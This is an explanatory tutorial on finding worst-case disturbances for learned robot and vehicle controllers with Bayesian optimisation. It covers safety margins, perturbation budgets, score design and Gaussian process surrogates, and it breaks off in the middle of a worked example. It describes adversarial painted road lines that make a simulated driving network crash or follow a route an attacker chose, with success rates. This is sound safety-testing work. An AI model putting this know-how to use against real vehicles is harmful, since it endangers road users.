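# Finding worst-case inputs to learned controllers with Bayesian optimisation

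## Learned controllers, worst-case inputs and why gradients are often missing

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that has learned from data or trial and error to turn observations, such as joint angles and velocities, into control actions, such as motor commands. Engineers test such controllers mostly in simulation and mostly under conditions close to those of training. A controller can pass thousands of these tests and still fail after one particular small disturbance. Bayesian optimisation is a method of searching for that disturbance with few simulations. It fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate to the results so far, then uses the model's predictions to choose the next test. It needs only a system that runs and a score for each run, so it works without the controller's weights, the simulator's equations or any derivatives.

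### A walking robot and a small push

The controller of a simulated walking robot reads the state of the joints and torso many times a second and sends a command to each motor. The motors move the body, which changes what the controller reads next, so the controller and robot form a closed loop. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested several robots of this kind, including a four-legged "Ant" with eight motors and a state of 29 numbers.

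A push to the robot shifts the position and velocity of its body at one moment, and the controller has to carry on from there. This shift is the perturbation, written $\delta$, and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps its size. Xiong and colleagues measured size in the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. Their budget for the Ant was 0.0075, so all coordinates of the state could change at once, each by at most 0.0075. The physical causes they had in mind were a bump in the ground or, for an aircraft, mild turbulence.

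The safety specification for such a robot can be very simple: the centre of mass must stay above some height $z_{\text{safe}}$. At each time step $t$ the robot has a height $z_t$ to spare or to lack, and the safety margin of the run is the worst of these values:

$$\varphi(\delta) = \min_t \,\big(z_t(\delta) - z_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

The margin is positive if the robot stayed up and negative if it fell. If the threshold is 0.7 metres, a push that lowers the centre of mass to a minimum of 0.9 metres has a margin of +0.2, and one that lowers it to 0.4 metres has a margin of −0.3. The margin uses the minimum over time because an average over a run of 1,000 steps would hide a robot that walked well for the first 950 and then collapsed. A query is one run under one chosen perturbation.

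The search problem is then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \varphi(\delta).$$

*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) posed the problem in this form for a wider class of perturbations, which could include the weather, the friction of a surface or the behaviour of other agents. A single negative margin shows that the controller violates its specification, and engineers call the search for one falsification. Any negative margin will do, not just the lowest, but minimising is still the sensible way to look. A run that ends at +0.02 is a better lead than one that ends at +0.2, and a record of passes alone would not distinguish them. Showing that the controller always meets its specification is much harder, because even if every push tried gives a positive margin, an untried one could still give a negative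 margin.

A learned controller runs in a closed loop, so its worst-case inputs differ from the better-known adversarial examples for image classifiers, where a few altered pixels change one output. A push that greatly changes the controller's next action may do no harm, because the controller corrects the error over the following steps, while a smaller push may start a stumble that ends in a fall hundreds of steps later. The score therefore has to come from the whole run. For the same reason, Ghosh and colleagues argue that local perturbations of the kind used on image classifiers are often not meaningful for dynamic systems.

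### How the gradient goes missing

If the derivative of the margin with respect to the push were available, the obvious approach would be gradient descent on the margin. By the chain rule, computing that derivative means differentiating through the controller and the simulator at every time step, and then through the scoring formula. A fault in any of these can make the derivative unusable.

The tester may not have the controller's weights, because a regulator or customer may receive the controller only as a program to run or already inside a machine. Xiong and colleagues assume that a real-world tester sees neither the controller's internals nor the dynamics of its environment. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar situation in industry, where engineers can often simulate a system for which nobody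 has an explicit mathematical model. The tester can still estimate a gradient by changing one coordinate slightly at a time and rerunning the simulation, but with the Ant's 29 coordinates, each downhill step then takes 30 runs.

Many simulators, and many of the renderers that draw camera images for a controller, supply no derivatives. Contact is a deeper difficulty, because the force on a robot's foot jumps when it touches the ground. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) gives a billiards example in which the white ball must knock the black ball to a target. If a shot misses the black ball, a slightly different shot misses it too, so the black ball's distance from the target does not change and the gradient is exactly zero. Similarly, when a walking robot's foot just clears a kerb, the gradient does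 not reflect the kerb until the foot hits it. Simulators can restore a gradient by softening contact, so that the force grows smoothly as two bodies overlap, but this makes the simulation less realistic. When Paulus and colleagues set the contacts of MuJoCo XLA, a version of a standard robotics simulator, back to a realistic stiffness, automatic differentiation returned incorrect gradients. They propose fixes for both the zero gradients and the incorrect ones, so a tester who controls the simulator can partly remove these obstacles.

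Thresholds in the score cause a different problem. If the score is 1 when the robot stays up and 0 when it falls, its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) works through this case with a step function. Adding random noise to the input and averaging the derivatives, a common remedy for rough functions, fails here because every sampled derivative is zero. Their average is therefore zero, even though the average score under the noise does have a slope. The variance of the sampled derivatives is also zero, so it does not reveal the error.

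Scoring each test by a margin instead of pass or fail removes most of this trouble, and the rest is milder than some of the literature suggests. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) searched for driving manoeuvres that make the cars behind an attacker crash into each other. They rule out gradient methods because their score, computed from a temporal logic formula, is neither convex nor smooth in the inputs, but that conclusion is too strong. The minimum of several smooth quantities has a derivative except where two of them tie, and a gradient search on a non-convex score may get stuck but still has a gradient to follow. Better reasons in their case are that the cruise controller switches abruptly between two control laws and that the driving simulator, CARLA, supplies no derivatives. Flat scores are also a poor argument for Bayesian optimisation in particular. Ramezani and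 colleagues point out that its standard form has difficulty learning anything credible when the score is constant over large regions. When a score depends on a threshold, trying to rewrite the score is therefore a better first step than changing the search method.

Even when the derivative exists, it may be useless because the run is long. The chain rule multiplies one factor for each time step. A small difference that grows by 2 per cent at each step is about 400 million times larger after 1,000 steps, and one that shrinks by 2 per cent at each step falls to less than two billionths of its original size. In real systems the factors are matrices that vary from step to step, but the effect is similar. An enormous derivative may be correct for a vanishingly small push but useless for predicting the effect of pushes as large as the budget allows. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning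 in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) links larger gradient errors both to longer runs and to prolonged stiff contact.

These obstacles can sometimes be overcome. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, averaged derivatives over a bundle of slightly shifted contacts, trained controllers with the result and moved them to a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. They differentiated with respect to the controller's weights rather than a push, kept the differentiated stretches short, and had full access to both controller and simulator. A tester with that much access should at least try the gradient, but it is unavailable to someone who has only a compiled program and a closed simulator.

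### Fit, choose, run, refit

Without a gradient, the tester has only the pushes tried so far and their margins. Random testing ignores these results when it picks the next push. Bayesian optimisation uses all of them to choose each new push, then adds that push and its margin to the results before choosing again.

1. Run a handful of pushes spread across the budget and record their margins.
2. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of the margin, to the records. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried push a predicted margin and a standard deviation for that prediction.
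3. Rate untried pushes with an acquisition function, a rule that combines the two numbers into one, and pick the push with the best rating. This step needs no simulation.
4. Run the robot under that push and compute the margin.
5. Add the result to the records, refit the surrogate and choose again. Stop at a negative margin, or when the allowance of queries runs out.

The cleverest part of the method is mostly how it chooses the next push. Suppose push A is close to an earlier near-fall, and the surrogate predicts a margin of 0.05 for it with a standard deviation of 0.02. Push B is in a corner of the budget far from any earlier test, with a predicted margin of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Based on the predictions alone, the search would run A next because its margin is smaller. A confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the prediction. With a multiple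 of two, A comes to 0.01 and B to −0.05, so the search runs B, where a fall is still plausible. If B has a margin of 0.18, the uncertainty in that corner shrinks and the search is likely to return to pushes near A.

Fitting the model and choosing the next query take computing time, so the method is worthwhile only if the queries themselves take much more. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), the source of the confidence-bound rule, explicitly states the usual assumption that evaluating the function takes more resources than finding the next point to evaluate.

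To illustrate with invented but reasonable figures, suppose that refitting the surrogate and choosing the next query take one second. If each query is a detailed vehicle simulation that lasts ten minutes, this adds less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. A search that needs 200 queries then takes about 33 hours, while 2,000 random queries take almost 14 days. If each query instead simulates a toy pendulum in ten microseconds, random testing can run 100,000 queries in the second that the surrogate needs to choose one. The overhead also grows during the search, because the work of refitting a standard Gaussian process increases roughly with the cube of the number of records. The method is therefore best suited to queries that last from seconds to hours. Ramezani and colleagues are rightly cautious even there, writing only that a surrogate "might be worth the additional cost" when simulation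 takes a lot of computation.

### Where the method came from

Searching with a surrogate predates the work on controllers. Srinivas and colleagues trace expected improvement, an acquisition function that rates a point by how far it should beat the best result so far, to 1978. They contributed the confidence-bound rule for Gaussian processes and the first proof of how fast such a search approaches the optimum. They framed the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machine to play while still learning what each one pays. One of their examples was finding the hottest place in a building by switching on as few battery-powered temperature sensors as possible. A tester of controllers has the same problem, but searches the perturbations within a budget for the one that causes the most severe failure.

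In 2015 Wabersich and Toussaint's *Automatic Testing and MiniMax Optimization of System Parameters for Best Worst-Case Performance* applied the rule to robots, searching for the surroundings in which a given system performs worst. By 2017 Bayesian optimisation was being used to test cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. In 2018 Ghosh and colleagues extended it to learned controllers, testing reinforcement learning policies for a simulated reaching arm and for an underpowered car that has to climb out of a valley. Their framework works the same way however the controller was made, so results on conventional controllers, such as the cruise controllers of Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, are also relevant to learned ones. In 2020 Xiong and colleagues tested walking robots, using expected improvement instead of a confidence bound.

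### Which way the sign runs

These works differ in whether high or low values are bad. Srinivas and colleagues maximise a reward, so their rule, which they named GP-UCB, uses an upper confidence bound. Wabersich and Toussaint use an adversary that maximises the robot's cost. Ghosh and colleagues minimise a safety margin, so they use the same rule with a lower confidence bound, called GP-LCB.

From here on a low margin is bad, and the search minimises it. Harm is the margin with its sign reversed. If $\mu$ is the predicted margin, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\kappa$ the chosen multiple, then

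$$-(\mu - \kappa\sigma) = (-\mu) + \kappa\sigma.$$

The bracket on the left is the lower confidence bound on the margin, and the right-hand side is the upper confidence bound on harm. Push B above had a lower bound on the margin of −0.05, so its upper bound on harm was +0.05. For push A, the bounds are 0.01 and −0.01. The same push has the smallest margin bound and the largest harm bound, so the two names refer to the same rule.

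Reversing only one of the two signs causes mistakes. Minimising $\mu + \kappa\sigma$ makes the search avoid untried pushes, when a tester wants it to explore them. The pseudocode in Wabersich and Toussaint's paper contains this mistake, although the equation in their text has the correct sign.

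## Deciding what may be perturbed, how far, and what counts as failure

Before the first query, the tester chooses which perturbations to allow and how to score the outcomes. The search can find the worst case only among those perturbations, as measured by that score. If either choice is poor, the failures found can all be trivial, or a search that finds none can be worthless as evidence that the controller is robust. A better surrogate will not fix either problem.

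### What the search may change

The search may perturb the closed loop by shifting the robot's state at one moment (like the push in the walking example), altering a sensor reading, applying a force while the robot moves, changing a physical parameter such as friction, or rearranging the scene in front of a camera. Perturbations of the same size can test the controller in quite different ways. If a push moves the robot's torso by 2 centimetres, the controller reads the new position correctly and can respond to it, whereas a 2-centimetre sensor error makes the controller start correcting a displacement that never happened.

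One search can vary several kinds of quantity at once. For a simulated reaching arm, Ghosh and colleagues used six variables: two for the target's position, two for a shift in the arm's position, and two for a shift in its velocity. For a simulated car in a valley, they used five: the car's starting position and velocity, the goal's location, and limits on the car's speed and power.

The number of variables grows much faster if the perturbation can change during the run. In another test by Ghosh and colleagues, a car must brake for an obstacle 5 metres away, using only a sensor to locate it. Each reading may fall anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. A constant sensor offset would need one variable, but they let every reading vary separately over 100 time steps, which takes 100 variables. The counts below show the effect of this choice; the force example is invented.

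| What the search changes | Example | Variables if constant | Variables if new at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at one moment | Four-legged Ant | 29 | – |
| Sensor reading | Distance to an obstacle, 100 steps | 1 | 100 |
| Disturbance force | Horizontal push on a torso, 1,000 steps | 2 | 2,000 |
| Physical parameter | Limits on a car's speed and power | 2 | – |
| Scene feature | Lines painted on a road | 2 to 4 | – |

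The choice between the last two columns should depend on the physical cause of the disturbance. A badly calibrated sensor has the same offset all day, while electrical noise differs from one reading to the next. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that failures usually unfold as sequences, which makes the space of possible disturbances combinatorially large.

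A common compromise is to divide the run into segments and hold the perturbation constant within each. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for falsification tools, uses this format for one of its two sets of tests. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, a steam condenser with a neural network controller. The simulation runs for 35 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds, so an input that could change at every step would have 3,500 values, but the rules divide it into 20 segments of 1.75 seconds each. If the condenser fails only when the input reverses twice within a second, no search in this format can find the failure. A search that finds no failures therefore covers only inputs that change at most once every 1.75 seconds.

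A static scene can also need many variables if the controller relies on camera images. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested robot-arm policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their 25 variables set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, the camera's orientation, and two sets of colours. Standard Bayesian optimisation becomes difficult with this many variables, so a tester should leave out any whose changes would have no plausible physical cause.

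### Boxes, balls and units

A budget needs a norm, which turns a list of changes into a single size. The two usual ones are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The Ant's budget used the $L_\infty$ norm. The $L_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line length. With two variables, the perturbations within an $L_\infty$ budget fill a square and those within an $L_2$ budget fill a disc. With more variables, they fill a box and a ball respectively.

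Suppose a horizontal push has a forward and a sideways component, in newtons, and the budget is 50. A push of (30, 40) has an $L_\infty$ size of 40 and an $L_2$ size of 50, so both budgets allow it. A push of (40, 40) has the same $L_\infty$ size but an $L_2$ size of 56.6, so only the $L_\infty$ box contains it. The corner of the box, (50, 50), is a push of 70.7 newtons. If the real limit is how hard a person can shove, the $L_2$ ball is the better choice, because the limit should not depend on which way the axes point. A box suits separate tolerances, such as several sensors that may each be wrong by their full rated error at the same time.

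The difference grows with the number of variables, $d$. The corner of a box is $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, a factor of 5.4 for the Ant's 29 coordinates. A disc fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25 per cent of its box. A budget of 0.0075 therefore doesn't define the allowed perturbations unless the norm is also given.

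Neither norm makes sense until the variables have comparable units. In the valley test of Ghosh and colleagues, the starting position may vary by 0.1 either way, and the maximum power by 0.001 around a value of 0.0015. A single budget of 0.1 on the raw numbers would allow negative power, while a budget of 0.001 would allow the position only a hundredth of its range. The mismatch is larger in the initial conditions that Xiong and colleagues list for an F-16, where the altitude may vary by 182 feet either way and the angle of attack by less than 0.0002 radians, a ratio of about a million.

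The remedy is to divide each change by the largest change allowed for that variable. If $w_i$ is the value, $c_i$ the middle of its range and $h_i$ half the width, then

$$z_i = \frac{w_i - c_i}{h_i}$$

runs from −1 to 1 for every variable, and the whole box is $\|z\|_\infty \le 1$. This scaling also helps the surrogate, which judges how similar two perturbations are by the distance between them. Without it, a few feet of altitude would count for far more than the whole range of the angle of attack.

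With a ball, the scales $h_i$ determine how perturbations in one variable trade off against perturbations in another. Under the condition $\|z\|_2 \le 1$, a perturbation can use 60 per cent of its position allowance and 80 per cent of its velocity allowance together, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, but not 80 per cent of both. The tester should be able to justify this trade-off between metres and metres per second. If they can't, a box with a separate range for each variable requires fewer assumptions.

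### Searching the allowed set

A box is easy to search because each variable has fixed lower and upper limits, which standard optimisers can handle when searching for the point with the best acquisition value. A ball takes more care because the limits on each variable depend on the values of the others.

The tester can instead describe the ball by the horizontal push's magnitude, from 0 to 50 newtons, and its direction, from 0 to 360 degrees, which makes the search space a box again. But pushes at 1 degree and 359 degrees are almost identical and lie at opposite ends of the direction variable, and at zero magnitude every direction gives the same push. A surrogate fitted to magnitude and direction will treat such pushes as different unless its kernel, the function that measures how similar two perturbations are, accounts for their similarity.

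Projection is another common method. The search proposes points in the surrounding box, and the program shrinks any that fall outside the ball until they touch its surface:

$$P(\delta) = \varepsilon \,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2} \quad \text{if } \|\delta\|_2 > \varepsilon.$$

If the push is limited to 50 newtons, projection turns the proposals (40, 40), (45, 45) and (50, 50) all into (35.4, 35.4). The simulator then runs the same push three times and, if it is deterministic, returns the same margin each time. If the program records the original proposals, the surrogate receives three different points with the same outcome and fits a surface that is flat along that line. The search uses three queries to get the information of one. With two variables, this waste is tolerable because only about a fifth of the square lies outside the disc. In ten dimensions, nearly all of the box lies outside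 the ball, so almost every evenly spread proposal would need projecting. Clipping each coordinate to fit a box causes the same problem if the search proposes points beyond the limits.

It is better to keep the surrogate in the original coordinates and rate only points inside the ball. Rating a point takes little compute, so the program can draw thousands of candidates. Giving each one a random direction and a length of $\varepsilon u^{1/d}$, where $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, spreads them evenly through the ball. If projection is unavoidable, the program should rate the projected point before simulating it, and record that point as the perturbation.

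Zhao and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem, because moving objects at random can contradict the robot's instruction. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl has to be near the plate. Their program repairs an invalid scene by finding the smallest change that makes it valid, which is a projection onto an irregular set. They subtract the squared size of the repair from the score, so two proposals that end as the same scene usually receive different scores. This penalty steers the search toward valid scenes.

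They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards those that score well. The penalty suits CMA-ES because only the relative scores matter. A Gaussian process model of the safety margin must also keep zero as the boundary between passing and failing. The search minimises the margin, so a penalty would be added to it, and a real failure at −0.02 with a penalty of 0.05 would be recorded as a pass at +0.03.

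### How large the budget should be

Measurements are the best justification for a perturbation budget. A sensor's data sheet gives its error, wind records give the strength of gusts, and repeated weighing shows how much a robot's load varies. Ghosh and colleagues centre their ranges on the values used in training, reasoning that a simulator's parameters are only estimates of the true ones. They take this to ensure that the failures they find can occur in the real system, but that holds only if the ranges match the size of the estimation errors. They let the valley car's power limit vary by a factor of five, which is more than most engineers would accept as estimation error.

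Xiong and colleagues had no such limits for their walking robots and raised the budget until random perturbations had made every available controller fail. They also warn that without a limit, perturbations can become unrealistic or impossible to defend against. The braking car shows how quickly this happens. It starts 5 metres from the obstacle at 3 metres per second and can brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, so it needs at least

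$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{3^2}{2 \times 3} = 1.5 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. Suppose the search could also raise the starting speed. Above about 5.5 metres per second, full braking from the first instant takes more than 5 metres, and no controller can avoid the crash. A search with that much freedom would soon report a large negative margin, but the failure would reveal nothing about the controller.

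The Toyota Research Institute of North America also argues in its slides that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a car surrounded by adversarial drivers, and that engineers have to write down the exceptions. A tester can limit the budget, write an exception into the specification, or check after each failure whether a different controller could have avoided it.

Zhao and colleagues automate a check of this kind. They run the policy four times in each scene and score the scene zero if all four runs fail, which steers the search towards scenes where success is possible. This suits their purpose of collecting successful runs for further training. It would be a bad rule for a safety test, because it discards the scenes with the most severe failures along with the impossible scenes. Even if the policy succeeds a quarter of the time in a scene, there is a 32 per cent chance that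 all four runs will fail.

Worst cases often lie at the limit of the perturbation budget, so the limit has to be exact. The ARCH-COMP organisers check that each reported input stays within its permitted range. In 2026 they rejected some inputs to an engine controller because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees and the rules required it to be less. Khandait and colleagues found that the original angles were just below the limit, but exporting them to a file had rounded them up.

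### From a written requirement to a margin

The margin for the walking robot came from a single requirement that applies throughout the run. Real specifications combine several requirements, and a few rules reduce them to one number. Each basic requirement becomes a quantity that is positive when the system meets it, so "height below 3 metres" becomes $3 - h$. "And" takes the minimum of its parts, because every part must hold, and "or" takes the maximum, because one is enough. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" is a minimum over time, and "eventually" is a maximum over time. Engineers usually write such specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing quantities that change over time, and call the resulting margin its robustness.

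Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must fly below 3 metres whenever its battery is under 30 per cent. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so at each moment either the battery $b$ is at least 0.3 or the height $h$ is below 3. The margin at that moment is

$$\max(b - 0.3,\; 3 - h),$$

and the margin of the run is the smallest of these values. A flight in which the quadcopter descends as its battery drains might look like this:

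| Moment | Battery | Height (m) | $b - 0.3$ | $3 - h$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.20 | −7.0 | 0.20 |
| Descending | 0.32 | 4.0 | 0.02 | −1.0 | 0.02 |
| Low | 0.28 | 2.5 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The run passes with a margin of 0.02, which comes from the moment when the quadcopter was still at 4 metres and the battery was nearly down to its threshold. If an updraught had kept the quadcopter at 3.5 metres for the last row, both entries in that row would be negative, the larger would be −0.02, and the run would fail.

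Ghosh and colleagues treat a lower margin as a more dangerous failure, but this holds only if the units are comparable. A quadcopter with 25 per cent battery has a margin of −0.05 whether it is at 3.4 metres or 50 metres. In both cases five more percentage points of battery would have satisfied the rule, and the maximum reflects only that smallest shortfall. If height matters to the tester, the specification needs a separate limit on it.

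Differences in units can also hide a quantity the search needs. One ARCH-COMP requirement for a car with an automatic transmission says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the road speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The margin is the larger of two numbers, the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the peak road speed. If the engine peaks at 4,000, the margin is 1,000 whether the road speed peaks at 20 or at 38, so it doesn't show the search that the car went too fast in the second case. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem. Dividing each quantity by its range reduces the problem, but Corso and colleagues caution that the tester may not know the ranges in advance. They also describe a method that scores each quantity separately and uses a bandit algorithm to decide which one to pursue.

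The minimum and maximum also put kinks in the margin where the requirement that determines it changes, and a standard Gaussian process models kinks badly. Requirements of exact equality are worse, because Xiong and colleagues' rules give "equals" one fixed value when it holds and another when it does not, so the score is flat almost everywhere. Replacing the equality with a tolerance, such as "within 0.1 of the target", restores the slope.

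A crash-or-no-crash score is flat in the same way. If the robot survives 100 pushes and each scores 1, the surrogate's predictions do not favour any region, and its uncertainty depends only on where the earlier pushes were. The search can then do little more than fill the largest gap between past tests, which is a slow way to spread tests evenly. The score starts to guide the search only after a first failure, when the surrogate predicts lower scores for nearby pushes, so it gives little help in finding that first failure.

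Averaging repeated runs helps only a little. With four runs per scene, Zhao and colleagues could get only a few distinct failure rates, and they report that the improvement from one scene to the next was often tied, which gave their search little signal. They got intermediate values by comparing each scene with a slowly rising threshold instead of the best result so far. Using distances is simpler when the simulator records them. For collisions, Corso and colleagues say the usual measure is the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles came to each other.

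### Lines painted on a simulated road

The choice of score can matter more than any other part of the method. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on the road in the CARLA driving simulator and looked for patterns that made a car leave its lane or crash. Their main target was a neural network, trained to imitate human drivers, that converted front-camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands.

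They limited perturbations to lines painted on the road instead of bounding a norm. The lines had a fixed length, width and colour and lay within a square as wide as the road. A single line had two parameters, its position and its rotation. A pair of parallel lines had three, because the gap between them could also vary, and two independent lines had four. They chose lines because these are easy to paint, resemble skid marks and would confuse few human drivers.

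Each simulated episode took 20 to 40 seconds. A grid over the two independent lines with 20-pixel spacing would have needed 12,960 episodes. Boloor and colleagues estimated that this would take about 45 days, although at 20 to 40 seconds per episode it would take three to six. They instead used Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement, running 400 random patterns to tune the surrogate and then choosing 600 more, one at a time. They compared this with grid search and random search, each also run for 1,000 episodes.

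The Bayesian search chose patterns at random for its first 400 episodes, so it did about as well as random search. After that it found successful patterns much faster and finished ahead of both alternatives on left turns, right turns and straight roads. This is good evidence that the surrogate helped. However, the measure was the number of distinct successful patterns, and a search can do well on it by making slight variations on one bad pattern. A tester who needs only one failure would care more about how soon the first appeared, and for that purpose 400 random episodes is a long start to a search over at most four variables.

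The comparison of scores is more instructive. Boloor and colleagues wanted to cause infractions, but an infraction either happens or does not, so they tried three graded substitutes. Let $\theta_t$ be the steering angle in frame $t$ with the lines painted, $\theta_t^0$ the angle in the same frame on a clean road, and $p_t$ and $p_t^0$ the car's positions in the two runs. The scores were

$$\sum_t \theta_t, \qquad \sqrt{\sum_t \|p_t - p_t^0\|_2^2}, \qquad \sum_t |\theta_t - \theta_t^0|.$$

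The three scores are summed steering, path deviation and absolute steering difference. Positive angles steer right, so the search maximised summed steering to send the car right and minimised it to send the car left. It maximised the other two scores. For each score and each kind of road, the table gives the percentage of 600 runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that stayed safe. Most of the remaining runs strayed into the opposite lane.

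| Score | Left turn: collision / safe | Straight road: collision / safe | Right turn: collision / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering | 0 / 18.2 | 0 / 99.0 | 9.5 / 72.2 |
| Path deviation | 0 / 64.6 | 2.5 / 23.8 | 24.0 / 57.2 |
| Absolute steering difference | 0 / 0.2 | 7.5 / 22.7 | 95.2 / 0 |

On right turns, changing the score raised the number of runs with collisions from 57 to 571, with the same simulator, controller and search method. On a straight road, 594 of 600 runs were safe when the score was summed steering, so a tester using it might have concluded that painted lines were almost harmless. With either of the other scores, the car left the lane in more than three quarters of the runs.

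Summed steering can miss a failure because opposite errors cancel. If a car swerves right by 0.3 for two frames and then left by 0.3 for two frames, the sum is zero, the same as for driving straight. The total absolute difference from a straight course is 1.2. The driving network was good at recovering from a swerve because its training had included random shifts of the starting position, and each recovery cancelled the swerve in the sum. On left turns, one successful pattern also made the car speed up, which the steering sum does not measure.

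Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, reasoned that an extreme steering sum was sure to take the car off the road if its acceleration stayed the same. They tested this on right turns with 375 double-line patterns, and the patterns with the most extreme sums did resemble those with the worst collisions. In the later work, however, right turns were the only one of the three cases in which the sum clearly separated successful patterns from unsuccessful ones, so the earlier test had missed the sum's weakness in the other two. A tester should therefore check a substitute score against real failures in every scenario where the search will use it.

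On left turns, path deviation did worse than summed steering, leaving 64.6 per cent of runs safe against 18.2 per cent. This is probably because it compares positions frame by frame. A car that follows the correct path faster than before is in a different place at each frame, so it scores highly without leaving its lane.

The 95.2 per cent success rate for the absolute steering difference comes from a search that concentrated on patterns that already worked, so it is not the chance that painted lines cause a crash. In the grid of double lines on right turns, the strongest patterns all had rotations between 90 and 115 degrees, so many of the 571 collisions may come from one weakness. Boloor and colleagues examined such a case by tracing which parts of the image had most influenced the network. The network steered right at 0.58 on a clean road but left at −0.18 with the lines painted. With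 the lines, the influential parts of the image resembled those for a kerb on a left turn.

The absolute steering difference is also not a safety margin. It has no value at which safe driving ends, so the tester still has to check each run for infractions, and a car could score highly by weaving within its lane. Boloor and colleagues recorded what share of the car was in the wrong lane. This does measure an infraction, but it is zero for every safe run, so it can't identify near misses. They did not test a margin built by the rules above, which would be the smallest distance between the car and the edge of its lane, counted as negative once the car crosses. That margin would measure both how close a safe run came to failing and how far a failed run went over the edge, and it would need no clean run for comparison.

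They showed that changing the score can change what counts as failure. In what they call a hijacking attack, the car has to pass through a junction without any infraction but take a route that the attacker chose. They recorded the steering angles of a car told to take that route, then searched for lines that brought the victim's steering as close as possible to those angles. This worked in 25.9 per cent of attempts to make a right-turning car go straight on, but never made a car that should go straight turn left. Every successful hijacking would have passed a specification that covered only collisions and lane edges.

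## Modelling the safety margin with a Gaussian process

After a few queries, the tester has a list of perturbations and a safety margin for each. A Gaussian process uses that list to predict the safety margin for other perturbations, with one formula for the prediction and another for its standard deviation. Both formulas depend on a few settings, and poor settings can steer the search away from the perturbations that cause failures.

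### From a list of margins to a prediction

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, chapter *Regression*) defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite selection of which is jointly Gaussian. Here each variable is the unknown margin at one perturbation. Before the first query, all the margins have the same mean and standard deviation, and margins at neighbouring perturbations are strongly correlated. Because of these correlations, measuring the margin at one perturbation also changes the predictions for its neighbours.

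Suppose the tester has run perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ and recorded margins $y_1, \dots, y_n$. At an untried perturbation $\delta$, the predicted margin $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$ are

$$\mu(\delta) = m + \mathbf{k}(\delta)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1}),$$

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = k(\delta,\delta) - \mathbf{k}(\delta)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(\delta).$$

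- $m$ is the prior mean, the margin that the model predicts far from any query, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones.
- $\mathbf{y}$ is the column of recorded margins, so $\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1}$ lists how far each one lies above or below the prior mean.
- $k(\delta, \delta')$ is the kernel, which gives the covariance between the margins at two perturbations.
- $\mathbf{k}(\delta)$ is the column of covariances between the untried perturbation and each of the $n$ tried ones. The symbol $\top$ turns it into a row.
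- $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances among the tried perturbations.
- $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance, which measures how much the margin changes when the tester reruns the same perturbation. The identity matrix $I$ adds it to the diagonal of $K$.

The first formula starts from the prior mean and adds a weighted sum of the differences between the recorded margins and that mean. The second starts from the variance before any queries and subtracts the reduction due to the queries. The recorded margins do not appear in the second formula, so with fixed settings, an unusually low margin leaves as much uncertainty around it as an ordinary one. The standard deviation at a point depends on how close the earlier queries were, so a large value does not mean that the controller behaves erratically there.

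The most familiar kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(\delta,\delta') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\delta-\delta'\|_2^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal standard deviation $\sigma_f$ is how far a margin typically is from the prior mean. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far a perturbation has to move before the margin can change much.

### Two queries on a sensor offset

Suppose the search can add a constant offset, scaled to run from −1 to 1, to one sensor. Two queries gave a margin of 0.6 at −0.5 and 0.2 at 0.5. The prior mean is 0.4, the signal standard deviation is 0.3 and the length scale is 0.5. The simulator is deterministic, so the noise is zero.

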